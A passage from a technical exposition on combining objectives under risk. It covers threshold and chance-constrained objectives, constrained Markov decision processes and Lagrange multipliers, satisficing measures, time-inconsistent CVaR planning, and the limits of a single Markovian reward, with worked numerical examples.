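| Add the scores | Y | Ex ante Pareto | Statewise dominance |
| Score the total | X | Statewise dominance; Pareto for equal risks and, with a shared forecast and α, for unambiguous preferences | Full ex ante Pareto |
| Replace each state's result with an equally good equal level, then apply the shared criterion | X if only totals matter; Y with enough concern for the lower result | Statewise dominance; Pareto for equal risks | Full ex ante Pareto; independence from unaffected components if equality matters |
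| Take the lowest worst case | Y | Ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance | Strong Pareto; gains that do not raise the lowest number |
| Compare all results from the lowest upwards | Y | Strong Pareto and strict statewise dominance, if components use the same rule | Continuity; the probabilities of states |
| Pool the components' lotteries | Y | Pareto when all components face the same lottery | Ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance in general |
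| Combine only components that rank outcomes alike | Does not apply | Ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance | Components that disagree about outcomes |
| Add exponential utilities | X if θ is below about 0.82; Y if above | Strong Pareto and statewise dominance | The components' CVaR rankings |

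## What if an objective is a threshold to be met?

Some objectives only require reaching a certain level. A delivery firm that promises delivery within two hours could choose the route with the best chance of keeping the promise. It could also accept any route whose chance is at least 95%, or any route whose average delay stays below a limit. Maximising the chance follows expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem covers it. Requiring a minimum chance or limiting the average delay does not follow expected utility, and in general a fixed weight in a sum cannot replace either requirement.

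### Maximising the chance of reaching a target

With a utility of 1 for every delivery that arrives in time and 0 for every later one, a route's expected utility is its chance of success. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that the converse also holds if the target can be uncertain. Suppose a continuous utility function U rises from 0 at the worst payoff to 1 at the best. We can read U(x) as the probability that an uncertain target T is no higher than x. The expected utility of a lottery X is then

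E[U(X)] = P(X ≥ T),

which is the chance that the lottery reaches the target.

If T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, a payoff of 7 reaches it with probability 0.7, and the objective ranks lotteries by their average payoff. A square-root utility on the same scale corresponds to a target that has an even chance of being below 2.5. Risk aversion corresponds to a target that is more likely to be low than high, because the first few units of payoff then raise the chance of success the most. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove the same equivalence in Savage's framework.

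The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target return depends on inflation. Suppose the target is 8% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low, and the two are equally likely. One portfolio returns 8% under high inflation and 3% under low inflation, so it always reaches the target. Another returns 3% under high inflation and 8% under low inflation, so it reaches the target half the time. The two have the same distribution of returns, so any utility function of the return alone ranks them equally. Subtracting inflation from both the returns and the targets can solve this problem. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that the ranking can depart from expected utility if the target changes with the lottery on offer, as when a promising option raises expectations.

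### What a count of targets leaves out

For components with fixed targets, Harsanyi's sum adds the chances of reaching each target. With equal weights, this is the expected number of targets reached. Here are two ways of running the reservoir, with two equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected number of targets | Chance of reaching both | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
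| Together | Both targets | Neither target | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apart | Supply only | Protection only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum ranks the two plans equally. Ex ante Pareto, extended to ties, requires this tie because each component has a 50% chance of success under either plan. But a town that needs both water and protection would prefer the first plan, and a town that can manage with just one of them would prefer the second.

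Bordley and LiCalzi set two other rules beside Harsanyi's sum. A group can maximise the chance of reaching everyone's target, or the chance of reaching at least one. If the targets are uncertain and independent, the utilities of an outcome x are

U₁(x) × … × Uₙ(x) for all targets, and

1 − (1 − U₁(x)) × … × (1 − Uₙ(x)) for at least one.

Both rules combine the components within each outcome and then average over outcomes, so the overall objective follows expected utility and satisfies statewise dominance. But both can violate ex ante Pareto. For example, the rule for all targets ranks a 49% chance of reaching both targets above the plan "apart", although "apart" gives each component a better chance of reaching its own target.

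The rule for meeting at least one target can also make a group more cautious than any of its members. In Bordley and LiCalzi's example, each member has the utility 1 − exp(−λx) for the same payoff x, and the group's utility has the same form, with λ equal to the sum of the members' λs. For two members with λ = 1, an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth a sure 0.38 to each, but only 0.28 to the group. The group would therefore choose a sure 0.3 over this lottery, even though both members would prefer the lottery.

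*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares such rules with the ways a machine can fail. A machine with parts in series fails if any part fails, while one with parts in parallel fails only if they all do. Bordley and LiCalzi also describe mixed cases, such as a house worth buying if it has either a reasonable price or both a good location and good facilities. A designer who knows how the targets combine can treat the combination as one component. Its utility is 1 if the combination succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a sum can include it without conflict.

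### Required probabilities

A chance constraint accepts a lottery only if its probability of success is high enough, say at least 95%. Suppose lottery A always succeeds and lottery B succeeds with probability 90%, so only A is acceptable. If we mix each half and half with a sure success, their probabilities of success become 100% and 95%, so both mixtures are acceptable. The independence axiom would require the mixture with A to remain better than the mixture with B.

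A firm that delivers 90% of its parcels on time fails the requirement. It can pass by adding an equal number of parcels on a route that never has delays, although the original customers wait as long as before.

An overall objective that follows expected utility can score all acceptable lotteries equally only if success doesn't affect the score. The score of a lottery that succeeds with probability p has the form a + bp. If p = 0.95 and p = 1 are both acceptable and have the same score, b must be 0, so a lottery that is certain to fail also has that score.

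Requiring a 95% chance that a loss stays at or below some level is the same as limiting the 5% VaR to that level, so the requirement has the same weaknesses as VaR. It doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds the level, and two investments can each meet it separately but fail it when combined.

Setting a separate requirement for each target gives less assurance of reaching all of them as the number of targets grows. Suppose each of ten targets is required to have at least a 95% chance of success, and each has exactly 95%. If the targets are independent, the chance of reaching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That chance is 95% if the failures always coincide and 50% if no two ever do. A count of satisfied requirements would be ten out of ten in all three cases.

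A designer who wants at least a 95% chance of reaching all ten targets, whatever their correlation, can require a 99.5% chance for each, since the ten chances of failure then add up to at most 5%. If the targets are known to be independent, the requirement for each drops only to about 99.49%. The designer can instead set the requirement on the joint probability directly, but this requires an estimate of how often the failures coincide.

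### Limits on expected cost

Researchers often model a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, a system is in some situation, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new situation. The probability of each new situation depends on the old situation and the action. (The usual word for a situation is "state", which has another meaning here.) A constrained Markov decision process has several rewards or costs. The system maximises the expected total of one, subject to limits on the expected totals of the others. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Eitan Altman's book about these processes, mentions self-driving car software that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

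Suppose an agent chooses once whether to run a machine. Running it gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and leaving it off gives 0 at no cost. The expected cost must not exceed 2. Running the machine for certain breaks this limit, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin and run it on heads, which gives an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 2.

The rule therefore ranks the toss above both of the options it mixes, which an expected-utility preference never does. It can also violate statewise dominance. Suppose a third option gives a reward of 1 at no cost. If the coin lands heads, the third option beats running the machine, because running the machine for certain costs too much. If the coin lands tails, it gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. The third option is better either way, yet the rule still prefers the toss. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the limit. If the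 costs are emissions that add up over a year, the average matters, and there is no reason to apply the limit to each toss. But if a cost of 4 would do harm every time, a limit on the average is the wrong requirement.

Even with many situations and actions, an optimal policy needs little randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if at least one policy satisfies all M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. The example has one limit, and the coin adds one action.

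### Why a multiplier is not a weight

The usual way to handle a limit is to put a price on the cost. For a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, the system maximises

reward − λ × cost.

This is a weighted sum, so it may seem that the right λ would turn the limit into one more term. Running the machine is worth exactly as much as leaving it off when 10 − 4λ = 0, so λ = 2.5. This λ is also the amount by which the best expected reward rises if the limit rises by one unit.

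| Policy | Expected cost | Sum at λ = 2 | Sum at λ = 2.5 | Sum at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Run half the time | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Never run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a multiplier below 2.5, always running the machine scores best, which breaks the limit. Above 2.5, never running it scores best, which wastes the budget. At 2.5 all three policies tie, so the sum does not single out the best one. The blog post calls the hope that an optimal multiplier will solve the problem "the scalarization fallacy".

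The multiplier does give the right value for the problem. If we add λ to the system's score for each unit of cost below 2 and subtract λ for each unit above, the highest score at λ = 2.5 is 5, the same as the best expected reward under the limit. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that the two values agree under suitable conditions in a much more general setting.

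The blog post uses rock, paper, scissors to explain the ties. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy gives Alice the same average result. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only the even mixture protects her from his best reply. Similarly, a policy must score best at the optimal multiplier, and changing the multiplier must not lower its score. Always running the machine fails this test because its cost is above the limit, so raising the multiplier would lower its score.

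Harsanyi's weights express a trade-off between objectives that stays the same whatever options are available, but a multiplier also depends on the options, because it expresses how scarce the budget is. If running the machine costs 3 instead of 4, the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 10/3, or about 3.33. With the multiplier still at 2.5, the sum would be highest when the machine runs all the time, at a cost of 3, which is over the limit. If the cost were 5, a multiplier of 2.5 would make the sum highest when the machine never runs, although the limit allows it to run 40% of the time for an expected reward of 4.

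*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several steps, in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If the robot chooses between its two options by tossing a fair coin at each step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

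No weights lead the robot to this policy. Let a visit to the base be worth 1. If one region is worth more than the other, the robot has no reason to visit the less valuable one. If both are worth the same amount below 1, it returns to the base every second step, so it spends only half its time in the two regions, which together require two-thirds. If both are worth the same amount above 1, it stays in one of them. If all three places are worth 1, every policy has the same sum, so the robot has no reason to prefer this one.

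Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the multipliers change while the system runs. After each round, the multiplier on a cost rises if the system went over its limit and falls if it stayed under. In the machine example, suppose the multiplier starts at 2.4 and changes by 0.1 for each unit over or under the limit. The machine runs at a cost of 4, which is 2 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 2.6. With the multiplier at 2.6, the machine stays off, so the cost is 2 under the limit and the multiplier falls back to 2.4. The machine therefore runs every second round, with an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 5.

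They prove that, under some conditions, this method satisfies every limit in the long run with probability 1 and comes close to the best average reward. However, stopping the updates and keeping the current policy may not work, since the policy at 2.4 always runs the machine and the policy at 2.6 never does. The system therefore has to keep using the current multiplier when it chooses actions. The blog post instead proposes updating the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. In its simple simulation, the policy then settles on the right mixture, but with the speeds reversed it keeps swinging between the extremes. According to the post, this approach still lacks a full proof.

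Another method adds the cost so far to the description of the situation and penalises every run that goes over the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that with large enough penalties, any optimal policy satisfies the limits on expected cost. But the method may be too cautious. In the example, every run of the machine costs more than 2, so a large penalty keeps the machine off and the reward of 5 is lost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks past costs, but contrasts its bounded adjustment of the reward with an earlier method that makes the penalty infinite once the budget runs out.

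These results bear on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that a fixed reward for each situation and action cannot express a class of goals that includes constrained processes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

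### Options that no weights select

With the machine's multiplier, the best policy at least tied for the highest weighted sum. If the system cannot randomise, the right option may not even tie, whatever the weights. Suppose three options give two components scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and each component must get at least 0.3. Only (0.4, 0.4) is acceptable. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so (0.4, 0.4) never has the highest sum.

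The point (0.4, 0.4) lies below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Neither endpoint is better than it on both components, but for any weights at least one endpoint has a higher weighted sum. This can happen whenever the set of options is not convex, meaning that some points between two available options are missing.

A fair toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each component an average of 0.5, which beats 0.4 on both and meets both thresholds if they apply to averages. At w = 0.5 the toss has the same weighted sum as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it still has to be chosen from a tie. If the thresholds apply to the result in each state, the toss is unacceptable, because one component always gets 0. The choice between the toss, which is option X, and the certain (0.4, 0.4), which is option Y, therefore depends on whether the thresholds apply before or after the uncertainty resolves.

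A sum can select (0.4, 0.4) if the measurements are first converted to a different scale, as the sum of square roots did earlier. For example, if a component's utility is 1 when it gets at least 0.3 and 0 otherwise, (0.4, 0.4) scores 2 and the other options score 1. The problem comes from adding the raw measurements, which Harsanyi's theorem does not in general support.

According to the blog post, random decisions are hard to explain and to hold anyone accountable for, so a designer may have good reasons to avoid them. But ruling out randomisation can make it much harder to tell whether any policy satisfies the limits. The question reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which computers can usually solve efficiently, if randomisation is allowed, but is NP-hard otherwise. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

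The post proves this with the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. A system travels between N towns and collects a reward each time it leaves the first town, with later rewards counting for less. Its total reward depends on how many steps it takes to return, so an upper and a lower limit on the total can force that number to be exactly N. Without randomisation, the system always leaves a given town by the same road, so it can return after exactly N steps only by visiting every town once. Checking whether the system can meet both limits therefore determines whether such a round trip exists.

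### Thresholds that no option satisfies

If each component in the last example needs 0.5 instead of 0.3, none of the three options is acceptable, and a rule that maximises subject to the thresholds gives no answer. Adjusting the multipliers does not help. A component that stays below its threshold keeps pushing up the price of falling short, and the guarantee by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold. The designer needs a further rule for comparing failures:

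| Rule | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the thresholds reached | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Minimise the total shortfall | 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Minimise the largest shortfall | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Give priority to the first component's threshold | Reached | Missed | (1, 0) |

Counting how many thresholds are met suits thresholds that are all-or-nothing, such as the minimum dose of a drug. Adding up the shortfalls makes more sense if a near miss does little harm, but it requires a common scale, as adding utilities does.

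A priority ordering does not require a common scale. A firm might require an average safety rating of at least 7 and use speed only to choose among the routes that pass. Strict priority for average safety itself satisfies the independence axiom, but priority for a threshold does not. Suppose route P has a safety rating of 9 and a speed of 1, and route Q has 6 and 10. Only P passes, so P is better. If we replace each route with a coin flip between it and a third route that scores 10 for safety and 4 for speed, the averages become 9.5 and 2.5 for P, and 8 and 7 for Q. Both now pass, and Q is faster, so Q is better. Under strict priority for average safety, P would remain better, by 9.5 to 8.

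The threshold version has the advantage that safety stops overriding speed once it is good enough. But the ranking changes abruptly at the threshold. If Q's safety rating rises from 6.99 to 7, Q overtakes P, so a small error in measuring safety can decide the choice.

### Satisficing measures

A designer can measure how securely each option reaches its target, instead of only sorting options into acceptable and unacceptable. *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* introduces measures for this, which are dual to risk measures and named after satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for looking for an option that is good enough. With CVaR, the designer fixes α and calculates a payoff, while with the dual measure, the designer fixes the payoff and finds the smallest α for which the CVaR reaches it. A smaller α is better, because the option then reaches the target even when only its worst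 few cases count. The paper argues that people often find it easier to specify a target than a tolerance for risk.

The earlier lottery pays 0 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.7. If the target is 5, its CVaR reaches the target at α = 0.4. If the worst payoff drops from 0 to −10, the chance of getting at least 5 is still 0.9, but the α at which CVaR reaches the target rises to 0.6. Unlike the chance of success, this α depends on how far the payoff falls below the target.

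Some satisficing measures also reward diversification. Suppose two investments each lose 100 with probability 4%, but never together, and the target is a loss of at most 40. Putting all the money in one gives a 96% chance of meeting the target. Splitting it equally lowers the chance to 92%, because a loss of 50 now occurs in 8% of cases. The CVaR version gives α = 0.1 either way, so it does not penalise the split. If the target is a loss of at most 60, splitting the money lowers α from 0.067 to 0, since the loss never exceeds 50.

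Preferences based on a threshold need not follow expected utility. Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2009), in *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory*, build a theory of choice around an aspiration level and show that the theory can explain Allais's pattern, which expected utility cannot.

*Multiple Objectives Satisficing Under Uncertainty* (Lam, Ng and colleagues, 2013) proposes criteria for judging how well a set of objectives collectively reaches its targets. The chance of reaching all the targets together is a special case, and the criteria also apply when the probabilities are only partly known. *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty* (Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, 2016) takes a similar approach to constraints, looking for a solution that satisfies them as well as possible. This can give an answer even when no solution is certain to satisfy them.

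A simple version for CVaR components is to find the smallest α at which every component's CVaR reaches its target. Here is how it ranks X and Y, compared with the joint chance of success:

| Target for each component | Measure | X | Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Chance of reaching both | 0 | 1 | Y |
| 0.3 | Smallest α | 0.714 | 0 | Y |
| 0.45 | Chance of reaching both | 0 | 0 | Tie |
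| 0.45 | Smallest α | 0.909 | None | X |

At a target of 0.45, Y fails at every α because it gives each component only 0.4. X passes when α is close to 1 because it gives each component an average of 0.5, but the components do not both reach 0.45 in either state. A designer who needs both targets met in the same state should therefore use the probability that both components meet their targets together, which is zero for both options at 0.45.

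## What happens when decisions are made in sequence?

Most of the choices discussed so far are made once, before any uncertainty resolves. A system that acts in steps learns part of the outcome along the way and can then choose again. The plan that was best at the start remains best at every later step under expected utility, but it may not under CVaR.

### A plan that CVaR abandons

Suppose a run has a 1/4 chance of ending immediately with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the agent chooses between the earlier lotteries A, which pays 0.4 for certain, and B, which pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. The agent uses CVaR at α = 0.5.

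| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at the start of the run | 0.2 | 0.125 | A |
| CVaR at the choice, if the run continues | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |

At the start the agent plans to choose A, but if the run continues it wants B. It has learned only that the run did not end early, and an early end would have given 0 under either plan. Economists call this change of preference time inconsistency. It is the same reversal that showed how CVaR violates independence, except that the added chance of 0 now comes before the choice.

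At the start, the early ending makes up half of the worst 50% of cases. The other half has a probability of 1/4, which is the worst third of the runs that continue. The agent therefore initially compares A and B by their CVaR at α = 1/3, which is 0.4 for A and 0.25 for B, and prefers A. Once the early ending is no longer possible, the agent goes back to α = 0.5 and prefers B.

An agent that foresees this would pay any amount less than 0.075 at the start to have B removed, because a sure payment lowers CVaR by the amount paid.

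### Commitment, memory and nesting

The simplest response is to choose a policy at the start and keep to it. This gives the best CVaR for the run as a whole, but the agent must take A even though B has the higher CVaR from that point on. The decision also depends on where the designer says the run begins. Two robots could face the same choice, and the one that had survived an earlier danger would choose A while the one that had just been switched on would choose B.

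Keeping to a plan usually requires memory. A gamble that could leave the total below some level is dangerous for an agent that has earned little and harmless for one that has already earned more. A standard method therefore adds the reward so far to the description of the situation, and uses the earlier formula that makes CVaR the largest score over all values of τ:

1. Fix a value of τ. The agent now has an expected-utility objective for its total reward, so it can work backwards from the last decision to find the best policy.
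2. Repeat this for other values of τ, and keep the τ whose best policy scores highest.

In the example, the agent keeps τ = 0.4, which favours A both at the start and at the choice. The agent therefore reliably follows its initial plan, but keeping τ fixed doesn't make that plan attractive when judged by the CVaR of the remaining outcomes.

The method's main drawback is the computation it requires, because the reward so far can take any value in a continuous range. Godbout and Durand report that many researchers consider it inefficient for this reason. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, use a learned version with an enlarged state and an auxiliary variable. This version covers CVaR, variance and several other risk measures, and they test it on simulated trading.

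Nesting removes the inconsistency by changing the objective. The agent applies CVaR to the last step, treats the result as a sure payoff, and applies CVaR again to the step before. When the agent chooses, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.4. From the start, B is worth 0 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 otherwise. This gives B a CVaR of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for A, so the agent prefers B both times. But the CVaR of the whole run under B is 0.125, so a designer who cares about the worst half of complete runs gets the wrong choice.

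Nested scores also depend on how gradually uncertainty resolves. Suppose a lottery pays 0 if several fair coin tosses all land tails, and 1 otherwise.

| Number of tosses | Chance of getting 0 | CVaR of the whole lottery | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0.998 | 0 |

The lottery with two tosses has the same distribution as B, yet B scores 0.5 if a single draw settles it. With nesting, the agent treats tails as certain at each toss, so it values ten tosses as if all ten would land tails. This is much more cautious than applying CVaR to the whole run. In the choice between A and B, nesting was less cautious, raising B's score from 0.125 to 0.25. No single α for the whole run corresponds to a given α per step.

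### Criteria that stay consistent

The entropic score is the same whether it is nested or computed over the whole run. If c is the score at a later step, then exp(−θc) equals the expected value of exp(−θx) given what the agent knows at that step. Averaging exp(−θc) over the earlier step therefore gives the expected value of exp(−θx) for the whole run. At θ = 1, B scores higher than A both at the choice (0.643 to 0.4) and from the start (0.439 to 0.284). *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) traces the use of this property in sequential control to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson.

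Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that hardly anything else has the property. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a new proof that needs only two time steps, where the original used infinitely many. For losses, the theorem assumes:

- Monotonicity and cash invariance, with a score of 0 for no loss.
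- Relevance: a positive loss with any positive probability has a positive score.
- Time consistency: if one loss scores at least as high as another at the next step, whatever happens in between, it also scores at least as high now.
- Law invariance: the score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss.

If fresh randomness can arrive at every step, the score must be entropic, with the average and the worst case as limits. The theorem also allows a risk-seeking version, but requiring convexity rules it out. Of the remaining scores, only the average and the worst case are coherent, so CVaR qualifies only at its two extremes. The worst case is consistent only in a weak sense. At the start, it ranks A and B equally because the run may end at 0 either way, but when the choice is made, it ranks A higher.

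This theorem depends heavily on cash invariance. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total payoff is also time-consistent, as long as it remembers what it has earned, but its certainty equivalent is not cash-invariant. A designer who doesn't need cash invariance can therefore choose from all the expected-utility criteria.

*Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) finds a similar restriction in continuous time for shortfall risk measures, which give the smallest amount of capital that keeps the expected value of some function of the remaining loss within a limit. These measures are time-consistent only if that function is linear or exponential.

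*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the degree of caution must also stay constant. This matters when later rewards count for less. If each step's rewards count for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, an agent that starts with caution θ should apply 0.9θ to its remaining rewards one step later. If it applies θ again instead, its caution effectively rises at every step, and it can abandon its plans.

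Beiglböck and colleagues avoid the restriction by weakening law invariance so that the score can depend on when information arrives as well as on the final distribution. Under a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent measures are then exactly the nested ones, which include nested CVaR. A designer can therefore have both time consistency and CVaR at each step if they accept that two tosses and a single draw with the same odds may receive different scores.

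Components that are consistent on their own can still produce an inconsistent overall objective. Suppose the agent chooses between options X and Y only after learning the state. Adding the components' scores, whether CVaR or entropic with θ = 1, favours Y beforehand and X afterwards, so the earlier violation of statewise dominance becomes a change of plan. Scoring the total favours X both times, but under CVaR the preference can still reverse in other choices, as it did between A and B. An entropic score of the total and a sum of exponential utilities both avoid these reversals, but only the sum preserves the components' shared preference for Y.

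### An error in dynamic programming for CVaR

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last decision. It suits expected values because an average of averages is the overall average. For CVaR, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 that has the agent keep track of a risk level instead of its past reward. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a grid.

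In the first example, the run continues with probability 1/2 under the worst-case distribution behind CVaR, down from 3/4, a factor of 2/3. Multiplying α = 0.5 by 2/3 gives the risk level of 1/3 that the initial plan uses. For a fixed policy, repeating this calculation at each step gives the correct CVaR.

But the method can fail when used to find the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with α = 0.5 and two equally likely situations. In situation 1, the agent can take a risky action, which pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or a safe action, which pays 0. In situation 2, the agent gets 10. At this α, the worst-case distribution can give situation 1 any weight from 0 to 1.

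| Weight on situation 1 | Value of the risky action | Value of the safe action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all weights | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The CVaR of a policy is the lowest value in its column, so the best the agent can do is 0, with the safe action. The method instead takes the higher value at each weight and then the lowest of those, which is 4. This lets the agent see the weights before choosing an action, when in fact it has to choose first. No policy achieves 4, and a finer grid doesn't help. The two actions tie at the weight that gives 4, so the method may even return the risky action, whose true CVaR is −14.

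Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the method, including one on planning the movements of automated vehicles. Value at risk does not have this problem, because one can write it as a maximum over risk levels, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. Methods that remember the past reward are also unaffected.

Godbout and Durand construct a problem in which no single policy based on the current risk level is optimal for every initial α. They recommend training a separate policy for the α the designer wants.

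### What a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markovian reward, a number that depends only on the current situation and action. The agent maximises the expected sum of these numbers, with later ones multiplied by increasing powers of a discount factor. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when such a reward can replace several objectives or risk aversion.

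Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, a suitable reward exists. For example, it can give 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But the designer must already know the policy. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide the agent among imperfect ones.

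Their first theorem concerns rankings of policies based only on each objective's expected return, meaning its expected discounted sum of rewards. If some Markovian reward reproduces such a ranking, so does some weighted sum of the objectives' own rewards. They compare this result with Harsanyi's theorem. Such a ranking ties any two policies that every objective ranks equally, as the tie version of ex ante Pareto requires. Harsanyi's theorem does not automatically extend to this setting, because a given environment allows only some distributions over runs, and there may be infinitely many possible runs.

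Ranking options by the lower of two expected returns puts a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) above either outcome. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the toss's expected return would be the average of the two outcomes' returns and so could not exceed both.

The theorem also excludes giving one objective strict priority, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective once another has reached its threshold. Strict priority for safety over speed, for example, fails because an agent that can randomise can make a loss of safety as small as it likes. For any finite weight on safety, some gain in speed will then outweigh a small enough loss. The exceptions are trivial, such as taking the minimum when the same objective is always lowest.

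Their second theorem concerns risk. If two Markovian rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5, and their discounted sums rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one sum is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent risk-averse by finding a new reward whose sum is the square root, logarithm or exponential utility of the old sum.

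The reason is easiest to see without discounting. A reward of 1 raises the square root of an agent's total by 1 if the agent has earned nothing, but by only 0.27 if it has already earned 3. A Markovian reward has to be the same in both cases, unless the description of the situation records the total.

Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent can reach each situation by only one route. The situation therefore already reveals the past, and any transformation is possible. They think this has little practical use because the designer would need a detailed model of the environment, and the reward would no longer work in a different one.

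### When a scalar reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues give the exact conditions under which Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. They start from a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, it has an expected-utility form, and the reward for each step can be the increase in utility from that step. But this reward may depend on the entire history.

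A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward Markovian. It requires that placing the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, and that this factor depends only on t. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where r(t) is the reward for the step.

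The expected square root of the total reward satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth. For example, adding a step with a reward of 3 before histories with total rewards of 0 and 1 reduces the difference in their utilities from 1 to 0.27. Adding the same step before histories with total rewards of 1 and 4 reduces the difference from 1 to 0.65, so no single factor fits both cases.

Exponential utility passes if rewards are never negative and the total is not discounted. With u = 1 − exp(−θx), a step that pays z gives

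u(t followed by h) = (1 − exp(−θz)) + exp(−θz)u(h).

The new reward is 1 − exp(−θz), and the discount factor is exp(−θz). At θ = 1, two steps with a reward of 1 each give 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which is the exponential utility of 2. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, because they keep the discount factor fixed, while Bowling and colleagues let it vary from step to step. The entropic family therefore also passes this test, but it needs an unusual discount factor.

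Memory can repair a failure of the fifth axiom but not a failure of independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus λ times the variance of the total. If λ is above 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which makes the total exactly 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and suggest recording the first reward in the situation. A reward can then make the right policy best, but no reward can reproduce the whole ranking, because the score violates independence. At λ = 3, a sure 1 beats a sure 0. The order reverses if each is mixed half and half with another sure 0, because the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores −0.25, while the second still scores 0. CVaR and limits on expected cost also violate independence.

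*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward, and gave efficient algorithms for identifying them. In one example, which Bowling and colleagues retell, an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two situations, and it doesn't matter which it takes where. If a Markovian reward makes both ways of doing this optimal, then both actions are optimal in each situation, so taking the same action in both is optimal too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a scalar reward suits only goals that are always comparable and share a common scale.

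### Utility of the average or average utility

A designer who replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear utility u must choose between the two criteria from multi-objective reinforcement learning mentioned earlier. If G lists a run's total return on each objective, scalarised expected return is u(E[G]), the utility of the average returns, and expected scalarised return is E[u(G)], the utility of each run's returns, averaged over runs.

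*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy whose average returns are 1.5 times another's on both objectives, although its utility is zero in every run. This happens, for example, if utility is the product of the two returns, the first policy gives (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the second always gives (1, 1). The first policy is better when judged by the utility of its average returns (2.25 versus 1), but the second is better when judged by average utility (1 versus 0).

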